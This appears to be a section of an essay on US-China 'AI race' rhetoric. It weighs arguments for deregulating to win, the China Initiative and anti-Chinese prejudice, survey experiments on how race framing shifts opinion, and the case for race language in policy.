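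The most important difference between ICBMs and AI is that AI has commercial customers. Only governments bought ICBMs, so a calmer debate could have led to fewer of them. Companies would keep building AI for banks, hospitals and programmers even if politicians stopped talking about China. Ending race rhetoric might make a government more willing to regulate AI or negotiate, but by itself it would do little to slow development.

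### Giving up rules in order to win

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that required some AI companies to report safety information. David Sacks later defended the decision by saying Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) connects the decision with the Action Plan six months later, which was titled "Winning the Race" and called for removing barriers to innovation. In 2025, Congress also considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the US would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not pass.

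Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each extra month of speed does more for national security than safety rules could, so a government should win first and regulate later. Abiri does not dispute that the countries are racing, but he argues that giving up safety rules would make the US safer only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers significantly, and arriving first brings more security than the rules would have. He thinks all three assumptions are false. He concludes that if both countries give up their rules, both will end up less secure.

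Abiri challenges the first assumption with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Ideas spread through published research, open-weight models and people who change jobs, so a rival can soon match any particular advance.

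The gap did narrow, but by less than the MMLU figure suggests, because the best models were all approaching the test's maximum score. More importantly, a short lead can last a long time. If American developers keep making advances and Chinese developers keep matching them six months later, the US stays six months ahead even though no single advance remains exclusive for long. In spring 2026, more than a year after Abiri's last figure, officials still estimated a lead of three to eight months.

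His case against the second assumption relies mostly on evidence from other industries. He cites research that found environmental rules had small effects on competitiveness, and says that emissions standards "created Tesla and BYD". Subsidies also helped both companies, and because BYD is Chinese, its success is unlikely to reassure Americans worried about losing to China. There is little direct evidence of how much AI safety rules slow developers down.

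A simple calculation suggests that many rules would shorten the US lead only slightly. Suppose the US is six months ahead, and a new law makes developers test each finished model for a month before release. The lead in released models falls to five months, but it doesn't shrink further with later models, provided that developers keep working on them during the tests. Now suppose that a law slows research itself by 5%. American developers then make 11.4 months of progress each year while Chinese developers make 12, so the six-month lead takes ten years to disappear. The loss would be greater if AI systems did much of the research, because a slower start would then lead to slower progress later. But rules like these would decide a race only if the burden were heavy or the lead very short.

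Whether the third assumption holds depends on the rule. Abiri says that unregulated AI will increase cyberattacks and propaganda in the near term, later help with biological weapons, and eventually produce systems that people can't control. Some rules would both reduce these dangers and protect the American lead. In 2023, for example, an intruder stole details of OpenAI's technology from its internal systems, and a law requiring better security would make such thefts harder. Other rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, would require the US to give up some speed for safety.

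Abiri's first point also weakens his third. If dangerous abilities spread within months, American rules cannot contain them for long, since a terrorist could wait for a foreign open-weight model with the same abilities and no safeguards. The rules would still give people time to prepare defences, and they would reduce the risk from American models, which have each new ability first. But rapid diffusion makes the case for an international agreement stronger than the case for national rules alone.

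China has not abandoned its rules either. Its 2023 measures on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft, which helped developers, but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict control over political content. Abiri accepts that China's deregulation is narrower than America's, so "mutually assured" is an exaggeration so far.

### Prejudice

People who describe AI as a race often present the US and China as opposed civilisations rather than as two countries with competing companies and some common interests. This can revive older Western fears of Asia, such as the 19th-century "Yellow Peril", which portrayed Asian people as a single hostile mass. Listeners may then become suspicious of Chinese people as well as the Chinese government.

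Some arguments about AI policy rely on a stereotype. AI Now describes a claim, common in the privacy debate, that Chinese companies have an advantage because Chinese society cares less about privacy. The experiment with Chinese internet users suggests that this is at least partly wrong. Reminding participants of the conflict with the US changed how much data they were willing to share, so their attitude is not simply a fixed part of their culture.

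The best-known example of harm is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned scientists who had not disclosed Chinese funding or jobs. In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and prosecutors had won convictions against only about a quarter of all defendants. The government arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped all charges a year later.

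The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no sign that prejudice had driven the prosecutions. But he said that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

The programme is weak evidence about AI rhetoric because it covered every field of science and grew out of a long-standing concern about stolen trade secrets. That concern has a basis in fact. In 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese firms. A government can investigate such thefts without treating every Chinese scientist as a suspect, and talking about competition with China does not by itself make an official prejudiced.

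Still, people who want the US to win have a practical reason to take this criticism seriously. According to a study cited by Abiri, 47% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and many of them work for American companies. If hostile language persuades some of them to leave, the US will lose people it needs to stay ahead.

### Whether race wording changes opinions

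All these criticisms assume that race rhetoric matters. The clearest test would be to ask people whether they support an AI safety law, after showing a random half of them a sentence about the race with China. No American experiment of this kind seems to have been published.

The nearest is a 2018 survey experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told all their American participants that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three news articles. The first argued that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of humanity. Participants then said whether the US should invest more in military AI, and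 whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

Only the article with the Musk quotation had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. The article in favour of investment changed little. Perhaps participants had already heard that argument, or the opening sentence about an arms race had already persuaded anyone open to it. Everyone read that sentence, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of race wording. The questions also covered military spending and cooperation, not regulation.

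Many participants did not see investment and cooperation as mutually exclusive. The correlation between their answers to the two questions was only −0.05, so knowing someone's view on one was almost no help in guessing their view on the other.

A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, found a larger effect in the opposite direction. After considering the threat of China leading the world in AI, 33% of participants preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible, still a minority but apparently 14 percentage points more than when they first answered. But the group seems to have asked the same people twice, with no comparison group, so some may have changed their answers because they could tell what the pollsters were interested in.

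Other polls include the trade-off in the question. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the US might lose its lead to China. In a similar survey a year earlier, most voters wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. These results are compatible because many Americans want the US to win but would risk its lead to get stricter AI rules.

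The language offered as an alternative to race rhetoric matters. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters several quotations without naming the speakers. 35% agreed with David Sacks that the US must "do everything we can to help our companies win" and remove red tape, while 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral judgement. The two statements differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not test the effect of the word "win". A call for good conduct is also easier to agree with than a specific policy.

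The wording of the safety measure matters too. In a June 2026 survey for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 71% of likely voters supported mandatory safety testing before release, while 59% supported federal testing for national security. Again, the two questions differed in policy as well as wording. The institute favours regulation, but its result suggests that advocates do not need to present a safety rule as a security measure to make it popular.

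Some people who worry about China still support regulating AI. In the message tests in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men feared that if the US regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same, which was also Senator Rounds's objection to the 2023 letter. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

### The case for race language

Politicians are slow to spend money on technical problems, and a rival gives them a reason that voters understand. The fear that followed Sputnik produced a false belief in a missile gap, but it also led Congress to create NASA and pay for better science and language teaching. In 2022 concern about China helped pass the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry. China is a capable competitor with a large military AI programme, and a government that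 ignored it because some companies exaggerate the threat would also be mistaken.

Supporters of the framing also argue that China is willing to talk because the US is ahead. Cold War history supports this only in part. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to give up its medium-range missiles after the US had placed its own in Europe. But in 1946, when only the US had atomic bombs, the Soviets rejected an American plan for international control, and they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when they had caught up. A country that is behind may refuse to negotiate because it fears that an agreement will keep it behind, which was also the Chinese complaint about the AI slowdown proposed in 2026.

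Even if the lead does help, that is a reason to have one, not to talk about dominance. The US could restrict chip exports and fund research while telling Beijing that it wants to avoid an accident that would harm both countries. American officials already do both to some extent, describing China as a rival in speeches and discussing safety incidents with it in private.

Race language is least useful when officials have to choose between policies, because an official who knows only that America must win has no way to decide between them. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that three speakers at an event in September 2025 all wanted the US to win but recommended different things. Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but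 wanted to spread American technology around the world. Senator Ted Cruz thought beating China should come before regulating AI. Amodei was mainly concerned about powerful AI in Chinese hands and Su about whose technology the world would use, so each could be right about a different contest.
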